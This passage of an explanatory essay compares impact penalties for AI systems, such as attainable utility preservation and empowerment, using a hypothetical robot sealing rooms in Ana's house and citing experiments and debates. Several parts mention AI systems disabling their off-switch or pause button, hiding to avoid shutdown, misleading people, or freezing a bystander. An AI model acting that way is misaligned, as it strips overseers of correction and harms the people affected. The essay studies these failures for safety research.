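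The penalty is again the same for the cellar as for the garden room. If only two rooms were open, though, sealing one would bring a penalty of 0.25λ. With random goals, the penalty for sealing a room therefore shrinks as the number of open rooms grows, as it does in the formula used to answer Pellegrino, although nobody designed random goals to have this effect.

These figures are averages over many goals. With only five random goals, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ = 0.33) that none gives the cellar the highest score, in which case the robot could seal it without penalty. The chance is the same for the garden room.

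Five random goals were probably enough in the experiments because the damage there was broad. A crate wedged in a corner interferes with almost any task involving the crate or the space around it, so a few goals are enough to detect the damage. But sealing one of five separate rooms leaves four fifths of random goals unaffected. Random goals are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular room is worth keeping, even though they detect broad damage well.

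Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small worlds, where the robot might wedge a crate, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and then return it to the belt, or stop a pallet from reaching somebody. The full version, which looked nine steps ahead, gave the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with the baseline in which the robot never acts, gave the best outcome in three. But when λ was above 1, the robot never finished its task, because finishing ended its chance of achieving any auxiliary goal, which made the penalty bigger than the reward.

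### One random goal in a larger world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and called for further research before anyone applied such penalties to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The robot is a character that moves around the grid and earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The researchers score its side effects by how much it disturbs patterns of green cells, which don't affect its reward.

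Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used only one auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network on views of the grid that the robot collected by moving at random. The network compressed each view into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They then compared the robot's side effects with those of a similar robot trained without a penalty.

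| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, preserving the ability to achieve one meaningless goal protected green cells. The goal was less arbitrary than "randomly generated" suggests, though, because the network had learned from what the robot saw in that world. When the researchers replaced the network with a random formula, side effects fell only slightly on three of the four tasks. The results with four and eight goals also surprised them, because more goals had meant fewer side effects in the smaller worlds.

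*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the method from auxiliary goals to any way of scoring actions, and adjusts λ while the system runs to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This justifies the choice of λ more clearly than picking whatever value works in a test. But somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, including whether a bricked-up cellar counts.

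### When new options count against the robot

The attainable utility formula uses absolute values, so a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal for each of six rooms, one of which was bricked up before Ana moved in. If the robot opens that room, one Q rises from 0 to 1 and the penalty is λ/5, the same as for sealing the cellar.

No account of why freedom is valuable supports penalizing every new option. Carter would say that Ana has gained freedom. Ronald Dworkin would say that she has gained something if the new room has any use, and has lost nothing if it doesn't. Gerald Dworkin's examples show that some new options are burdens, but the penalty also applies to new options that aren't.

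Turner and colleagues had a different reason for counting gains. Suppose that people are about to switch the robot off to correct a mistake. If it hides, it can achieve far more of its auxiliary goals than if it does nothing and is switched off. A penalty that counts only losses does not discourage hiding. In the test with the off-switch, the version that counted only losses disabled the switch, while the version that counted both gains and losses left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between versions that used the baseline in which the robot never acts, but they pointed out that counting gains also makes it harder for a robot to bring about changes that people want.

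So the formula discourages the robot from both destroying options and gaining power. Discouraging gains in power makes sense only because the formula measures the robot's own abilities, and that also makes the formula a poor measure of what Ana loses.

### The robot's options and Ana's

In all these formulas, R, V and Q describe what the robot can do. This suits designers who worry that people will later want to give the robot another task. It goes wrong when the robot's abilities differ from Ana's, as with the slab that only the robot could lift.

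Suppose the library has one key. If the robot gives the key to Ana, she can use the room as before, but the robot can no longer get in by itself and incurs a relative reachability penalty of 0.2. If it keeps the key, Ana is locked out and the robot incurs no penalty. The robot could still fetch her a book if she asked, so in a sense she hasn't lost everything the library offered, but she now depends on the robot's cooperation for what remains.

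*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* makes a related objection to relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which is that a state of the world can remain reachable even when a particular person can no longer influence whether it comes about. If the robot carried Ana to a different room each day whatever she did, she would still reach every room, but she would have no say in which room she was in.

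Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is one measure of a person's influence. It is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that the person's choice of action could carry about what happens next. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. With five rooms open, Ana's empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. With four it is 2 bits, so she loses about 0.32 bits whichever room the robot seals.

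This measures Ana's options rather than the robot's, but it still gives every room the same weight and ignores what the outcomes are. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a robot could replace one reachable outcome with another and leave empowerment unchanged. For example, it could brick up Ana's library and dig her a second cellar, and she would still have 2.32 bits of empowerment.

Recent work on AI assistants often uses a variant called effective empowerment, which is based on what a person tends to do. Suppose Ana goes to the garden room, library, workshop and store with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and never goes to the cellar. Her choice carries 1.85 bits of information. Sealing the cellar doesn't change this figure. If the robot seals the garden room and she divides her time among the other three rooms in the same proportions as before, the figure falls to 1.46 bits.

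Effective empowerment therefore gives the same result for the cellar as the evidence-based weights, but only because it treats "nobody would use it" as a prediction about Ana. If she never read, it would leave her library unprotected too.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many goals she could achieve. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate the probability V(g) that she would achieve it if she had it. Her power, in bits, is

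W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

When ζ is above 1, reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. If ζ is 2, two goals a person is sure to achieve if she tries contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals that each have an even chance of success contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1. If she can be sure of achieving any one of *k* goals, W is log₂ *k*, so sealing one of Ana's five rooms is again a loss of 0.32 bits.

The robot's objective adds up −1/X for each person, rather than her bits, and then adjusts the total. X is the sum inside the person's logarithm. Going from five sure options to four lowers Ana's contribution from −0.2 to −0.25, a loss of 0.05, while going from two to one would lower it by 0.5. The formula used to answer Pellegrino has the same pattern, but Heitzig and Potham reach it from a concern about inequality. Someone with at least two sure options can gain less than 0.5, so no increase in her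 power can make up for taking another person from two sure options to one.

The model also allows for mistakes, which means the robot could slightly increase Ana's measured power by sealing the cellar. Suppose Ana is five times as likely to enter the room she wants as to enter any particular other room by mistake. With five rooms she gets the right one 5/9 of the time, and with four rooms 5/8 of the time. If ζ is 2, then X is 5 × (5/9)² = 1.54 with five rooms and 4 × (5/8)² = 1.56 with four.

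Heitzig and Potham regard it as an advantage that their robot would not overwhelm people with options. That is reasonable when a robot is deciding how many buttons to offer, but less so when the rooms already exist. Since all the goals have equal weight, sealing the library would increase Ana's power as much as sealing the cellar.

The objective was tested in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the place she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that a robot can do something useful just by widening a person's options, though the test included only one person and one obvious obstacle.

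Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations was more mixed. The robot would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, which might prevent Ana's complaint that nobody had asked her. But it might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more goals, and a robot that considered itself very useful to people might disable its own pause button. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in the robot's ability partly to prevent such behaviour. Measuring people's options instead removes one problem but can bring this one back, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find further faults.

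### Assistants that widen one person's options

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how often increasing one person's options reduces someone else's. It uses simulated 5 × 5 grids that contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and others learned to infer her goal and help her reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which these assistants left the bystander with less effective empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. Each figure comes from 100 layouts.

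| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96 per cent figure resulted from the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly freezing the bystander. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculations already treated the bystander's movements as random.

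Some of the other losses depend on comparing the assistant with one that acts at random. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving it didn't help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, so the helpful assistant counted as disempowering the bystander. If the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box alone would not have counted as a loss.

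The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer of her goals. As the paper acknowledges, nobody knows how much weight to give each person, so the problem of weighting goals also arises with people.

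Outside such grids, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train a coding assistant. A programmer who types a predictable line isn't deciding much, so the assistant should type it for her and stop when she reaches a real choice. The method works as follows:

1. Take a program that somebody has already written, and cut it off at a random point.
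2. Use a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code is.
3. Find the longest stretch that is still predictable enough to pass a fixed threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. They didn't find its suggestions significantly more relevant. Each participant worked on one of two short programming problems, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary software work.

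People seem to like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, which fits the experiments on keeping decision rights. But the method protects choices that are hard to predict, and people predictably ignore an option nobody would use, so an assistant trained this way would have no reason to preserve the cellar. If Ana always spent her evenings in the library, the assistant might take her there without asking.

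Researchers have also begun to check how existing chatbots affect people's control over their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests in which a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and a model scores well if it helps without revealing the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real use of AI assistants, warns that training them to satisfy users in the short term may disempower users in the long term. It leaves cases where AI narrows people's options for future research. Losses of unused options may be especially hard to find in records of real use, since people seldom mention things they were never going to do.

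## What each way of counting lost options gets wrong

The standard penalties treat every room alike mainly because their designers had no better figures, so a designer who has thought about the cellar might choose a different rule. There are four main candidates:

1. Equal counting: charge the same for every lost option. Someone who counts freedoms without judging them, as Steiner does, would choose this rule. So would a designer who believes that people are equally likely to want each option.
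2. Goal weights: charge for a lost option only if some plausible goal would use it, and charge more for likelier or more important goals. Ronald Dworkin and Kymlicka's position supports this rule if we know people's goals, and the position based on uncertainty supports it if we don't.
3. Minimum weights: use goal weights, but add a small charge for every option. This suits Carter and Sher, who think that freedom has some value in addition to what people will do with it.
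4. Asking first: close nothing until the person whose option it is has agreed. This follows from the view that freedom matters because of how people ought to treat one another.

### The four rules in Ana's house

Suppose the robot gains 0.1 by sealing any one room, and the designer subtracts the full penalty. The goal weights are the evidence-based ones from earlier, the cellar is 60% as good as the store for storage, and the store cannot fail. The minimum-weights rule is a mix of 90% goal weights and 10% equal counting.

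| Room sealed | Equal counting | Goal weights | Minimum weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden room | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Library | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Workshop | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Store | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.056 |
| Cellar | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |

The robot seals a room if the penalty is below 0.1. Under equal counting, it therefore leaves the cellar open. With goal weights or minimum weights, it seals the cellar but leaves the garden room open. If the robot has to ask first, it seals whichever rooms Ana agrees to.

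The table also shows that goal weights and minimum weights would let the robot seal the store, because Ana could move her boxes to the cellar at a loss of only 0.04. The problem is that the penalty is scaled too low, so a little robot effort counts for more than Ana's damp boxes. If the designer multiplies every penalty by 3, the penalty for sealing the store rises to 0.12 under goal weights and about 0.17 under minimum weights, and the robot no longer seals it. The penalty for sealing the cellar is still only 0 under goal weights and 0.06 under minimum weights. With minimum weights, any scale between about 1.8 and 5 protects the store and lets the robot seal the cellar. With equal counting, no scale does this, because the robot may seal either any room or none.

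Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that a useful scale can be hard to find. Designers often start with a high scale and lower it until the robot does its job, but a single step can turn a robot that does nothing into one that is unsafe. A designer who tried 10 and then 1 in Ana's house would miss the useful range.

### Ninety-five worthless rooms

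If 95 useless rooms are added to the house, equal counting averages over all 100 rooms. The penalty for sealing the garden room then falls from 0.2 to 0.01, even though the room itself hasn't changed, and the robot seals it. The robot could go on to seal every room in the house, for a total gain of 10 and a total penalty of 1.

The dilution is worse with random goals of the kind used in attainable utility preservation. In the simple model used earlier, the average penalty for sealing one of *n* rooms is λ/*n*², which is 0.04λ for five rooms and 0.0001λ for a hundred. Goal weights avoid this dilution because the 95 extra rooms have no weight. With minimum weights, the penalty for the garden room falls only from 0.38 to 0.361.

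A designer could stop the dilution by adding up the losses instead of averaging them. If each lost room adds 0.2 to the penalty however many rooms there are, the garden room is safe again. But suppose Ana wants a heater that is worth 1 to her, and its pipes would block twenty of the worthless rooms. The penalty for installing it would be 4, so the robot would refuse.

Summing also makes the penalty grow when the designer describes the same alternatives in more detail, even if the detail is irrelevant. If the house has ten lamps, each of which can be on or off, there are 1,024 possible states for each room Ana might be in. Sealing the cellar then removes 1,024 of 5,120 states. The average loss is still 0.2, but a penalty of 0.2 for each lost state adds up to about 205. Averaging avoids this problem, but it goes wrong when there are many worthless alternatives.

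Averaging also distorts the penalty if the designer's list describes some rooms in more detail than others. Suppose the list has one state for each of the four good rooms and 96 for the cellar, one for every place an old crate could stand. The penalty is then 0.96 for sealing the cellar and 0.01 for sealing the garden room. This is a practical case of Sugden's objection to counting, since which room the robot protects depends on how the designer divided up the house.

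Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a practical penalty could use a set of representative states instead of all states. That would help if one state stood for all 95 worthless rooms, but someone has to decide which rooms are alike. Raising the scale of the penalty doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for worthless rooms by the same factor. For the same reason, the automatic adjustment of λ in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* could make a robot more careful overall but couldn't correct the ratio between the penalties for the garden room and the cellar.

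*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a penalty that still averages losses across several value functions, each measuring success at a different goal. If most of those goals were unrelated to the damage, averaging would dilute the penalty in the same way.

### Turner's account of impact

Alexander Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, has an account of impact in which a bare option loss doesn't count at all. In *Attainable Utility Theory*, he argues that people regard an event as a big deal when it changes how well they can get what they want. Scrambling stars that nobody will ever reach would change the universe enormously but matter to no one. Likewise, the bricks in the cellar doorway don't matter if Ana can do everything she might want to do as well as before.

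Readers of the post tested this with examples. One described a taxi driver who doesn't care where he goes. Learning his passenger's address changes what he will do next but not how well things will go for him. Turner answered that the driver has learned something without being affected in the relevant sense. Another reader imagined the destruction of a distant planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out, and thought it would still feel like a big deal. Turner said it wouldn't feel that way to him. Reports of how a loss feels can't settle much, because someone who values options for their own sake will say that losing the cellar feels like a big deal too.

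Turner granted that his claim is tautological but thought it worth making, because earlier writers on side effects had focused on vases and states of the world and said little about people's ability to get what they want. But a tautology can't settle the dispute about the cellar. If Ana wants to have five rooms, sealing one leaves her less able to get what she wants. The cellar is irrelevant on Turner's account only if we have already decided that her wish to keep an option doesn't count.

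In *Value Impact*, Turner distinguishes events that matter only to people with certain values (value impact) from events that matter to almost anyone nearby (objective impact). Finding $100 has objective impact because it is useful whatever your goals are. Losing the library is closer to value impact because it matters mostly to people who read. Checking how an event affects a few random goals is better at detecting objective impact than value impact.

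Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a more exact argument for goal weights. In their model, a robot starts work without knowing a person's true goal, and the person later reveals it completely. If there is a chance *p* of this at each step, the robot does best by treating each state as worth

(1 − *p*) × average reward now + *p* × average value of the best it could do once it knew the goal

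Both averages weight each possible goal by its probability. If keeping the cellar open doesn't help with any possible goal, it adds nothing to the second average. The paper also shows that the future-task method is roughly the special case in which every state is equally likely to be the goal. A designer who uses equal counting for this reason therefore assumes that Ana is as likely to want the damp cellar as the garden room.

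The theorem leaves open where the probabilities come from. Turner and colleagues admit that these probabilities are hard to specify, and suggest that existing penalties work reasonably well for many different sets of them. They tested this in two small worlds by comparing a robot whose penalty used 20 random auxiliary goals with a robot that had no penalty. After each robot had acted for ten steps, they calculated how well it could pursue a newly revealed goal. In a world with a crate, the robot with the penalty did better on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world with a person it might bump into, it did better on only 493, though it was slightly ahead on average because its wins were larger. This is weak support for the idea that a designer needn't worry about the probabilities.

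### Shah's doubt about value-free penalties

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a penalty can have three attractive features at once:

- It doesn't depend on what people value.
- It prevents every catastrophe.
- It leaves the robot able to do useful work.

Any two of the three are easy to combine. Suppose a robot can get a reward of at most 1, and the designer subtracts 2 for any action. This penalty requires no assumptions about people's values and keeps every room open, but the robot will never move.

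Shah also imagines a world in which people care enormously about being better than machines at the board game Go. In that world, building a program that beats the human champion would be a catastrophe, although it would change little else. A penalty that ignored people's values could prevent this only if it also prevented many harmless programs.

Equal counting runs into the same difficulty in Ana's house. It gives every room the same weight, whatever the room is good for, so a high scale stops the robot from sealing even a useless room and a low scale lets it seal the garden room. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant. The designer penalises the plant's AI controller for the mass of waste it releases, so the controller chooses a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste but only harmless gases. If the designer raises the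 penalty's scale far enough to prevent this, the plant shuts down.

Turner replied that Shah was making a claim about every possible penalty, and that people easily mistake "I can't see how to do this" for "it can't be done". He also asked for an example of a terrible outcome that a good value-free penalty would permit. Shah acknowledged he had no proof, but thought anyone proposing such a penalty should explain why his argument does not apply to it.

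Turner's other reply was that a penalty can respond to people's values indirectly. If Ana would switch the robot off for sealing her library, sealing it would ruin the robot's chances of achieving its auxiliary goals, so the penalty would be large. Shah thought this might help, but pointed out that it depends heavily on the circumstances. It works only if Ana would find out and could switch the robot off. Relying more on her approval also makes the penalty less value-free.

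Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she largely agreed with Shah, and that a penalty probably can't be both value-free and useful. Her group's 2018 experiments show one way a penalty can depend on values. Although the formula for each penalty was neutral between goals, the researchers tried eight scales for it, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the robot could not see.

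Turner once listed freedom from value judgements among the requirements for a good penalty, but he no longer endorses that way of grading penalties. He has also collected the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. One is that getting useful work out of a robot may be much harder if it has to keep its effects small. Another is that competition gives companies a reason to skip any safety measure that takes extra computing or training time.

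Shah's argument is strong against equal counting, but goal weights have a related problem. Designers turned to general penalties because they couldn't list everything that matters, and a list of plausible goals is another list of what matters. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers can get the value functions in a penalty wrong just as they can get the original reward wrong. A defender of goal weights can reply that even an incomplete list can be an improvement, and this is true for the goals on the list, because a designer who knows only that people want gardens more than damp cellars can already do better than equal counting.

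### Goals missing from the list

Suppose a designer works out the goal weights by studying households in which nobody reads. The library gets a weight of 0, although the right figure for Ana is 0.3. The robot's penalty for sealing the library is then 0 under goal weights and 0.02 under minimum weights. Sealing it gains the robot 0.1, so it does so in both cases. Equal counting would have prevented this, as would asking Ana.

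Raising the minimum weight doesn't solve this problem, because the library and the cellar look the same on the designer's list. Any minimum high enough to protect the forgotten library also keeps the cellar open. A small minimum stops the robot from closing rooms for trivial gains, but it gives little protection against a serious mistake in the list.

The less effort a robot saves by sealing a room, the more confident its designer should be that nobody will want the room before giving it no weight. If there is a chance *e* that the room serves a forgotten goal worth 0.3, sealing it loses 0.3*e* on average. When the saved effort is worth 0.1, sealing the room is worthwhile on average only if *e* is below a third. When the saved effort is worth 0.001, *e* has to be below 1 in 300.

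The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people can correct them. If the designer wrongly treats the cellar as useful, the robot wastes some effort but can still seal the room next year, whereas a permanent seal can't be undone if the cellar turns out to be useful. In the 2022 experiments, Turner and colleagues also tested the robots on a goal that rewarded reaching a target without side effects, and on the opposite goal. In the two worlds, the robot with the penalty scored 472 and 495 points more than the other robot on the original goal, and only 2 and 20 points less on the opposite one. It therefore lost little by keeping the crate out of the corner, even if the designer turned out to want it there.

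A single list may also control many robots. If a million households share a list and 1 per cent have a use for their cellars, 10,000 households could lose a room they needed. The average household might still be better off, so a designer who looked only at averages would miss these losses.

Ana's house already contains some evidence of her goals. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Shah and others in which a robot assumes that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Full bookshelves would suggest that Ana reads, even if the designer's list gave reading no weight. An open cellar is weaker evidence of what she wants, because leaving the door unsealed takes no effort.

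### The costs of asking

The robot can also find out about a missing goal by asking Ana. In the table, the robot gains 0.1 by sealing a room, and Ana loses 0.3 if the room serves a goal the designer forgot. If the robot asks, she tells it correctly whether she needs the room.

| Chance of a forgotten goal | Best expected result without asking | Expected result of asking | Most that asking is worth |
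|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Asking is most useful when the robot has real doubt about what to do. If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.01 to Ana, the robot should ask when the chance of a forgotten goal is 0.1, but not when it is below 0.05. This reasoning treats her answer only as information. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to Ana would want the robot to ask even if it already knew what she would say.

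If the robot asked Ana about 96 useless rooms one by one, she would lose almost 1 in total, and she would probably start agreeing without thinking. The robot could ask about all the rooms in one question, but then she might not notice that the list included her library.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high penalty as a signal that the robot should ask for feedback. With goal weights, the robot would never ask about a room that serves a forgotten goal, because the penalty for sealing it is zero, yet this is where Ana most needs it to ask. A minimum weight is more useful here. A penalty of 0.02 is too small to stop the robot from sealing the library, but it could be enough to prompt a question, as long as the designer doesn't let worthless rooms dilute it. The drawback is that the robot would ask about the cellar too.

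Krakovna and colleagues discuss other researchers' method for choosing which questions a robot should ask its supervisor. The designer marks some features of the world as ones the robot may change, and the robot asks about others. Krakovna and colleagues note that someone first has to supply the list of features. A robot whose list didn't distinguish the library from the other rooms could not ask about it.

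AI agents may also fail to ask when they should. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports training AI agents to avoid harmful actions by showing them examples of what not to do. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper presents this as further evidence that agents need examples of good questions as well as bad actions.

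A designer could block certain actions until a person approves them, instead of relying on the agent to recognise its own doubt. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts its own use of a veto with the future-task method and attainable utility preservation, which add a term to the reward and protect the agent's own options. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty, but it can't outweigh a veto. In Ana's house, a veto would keep the cellar open until she agreed to close it, however much effort the robot could save. But Ana can't speak for the next owner, who may be the one with a use for the cellar.
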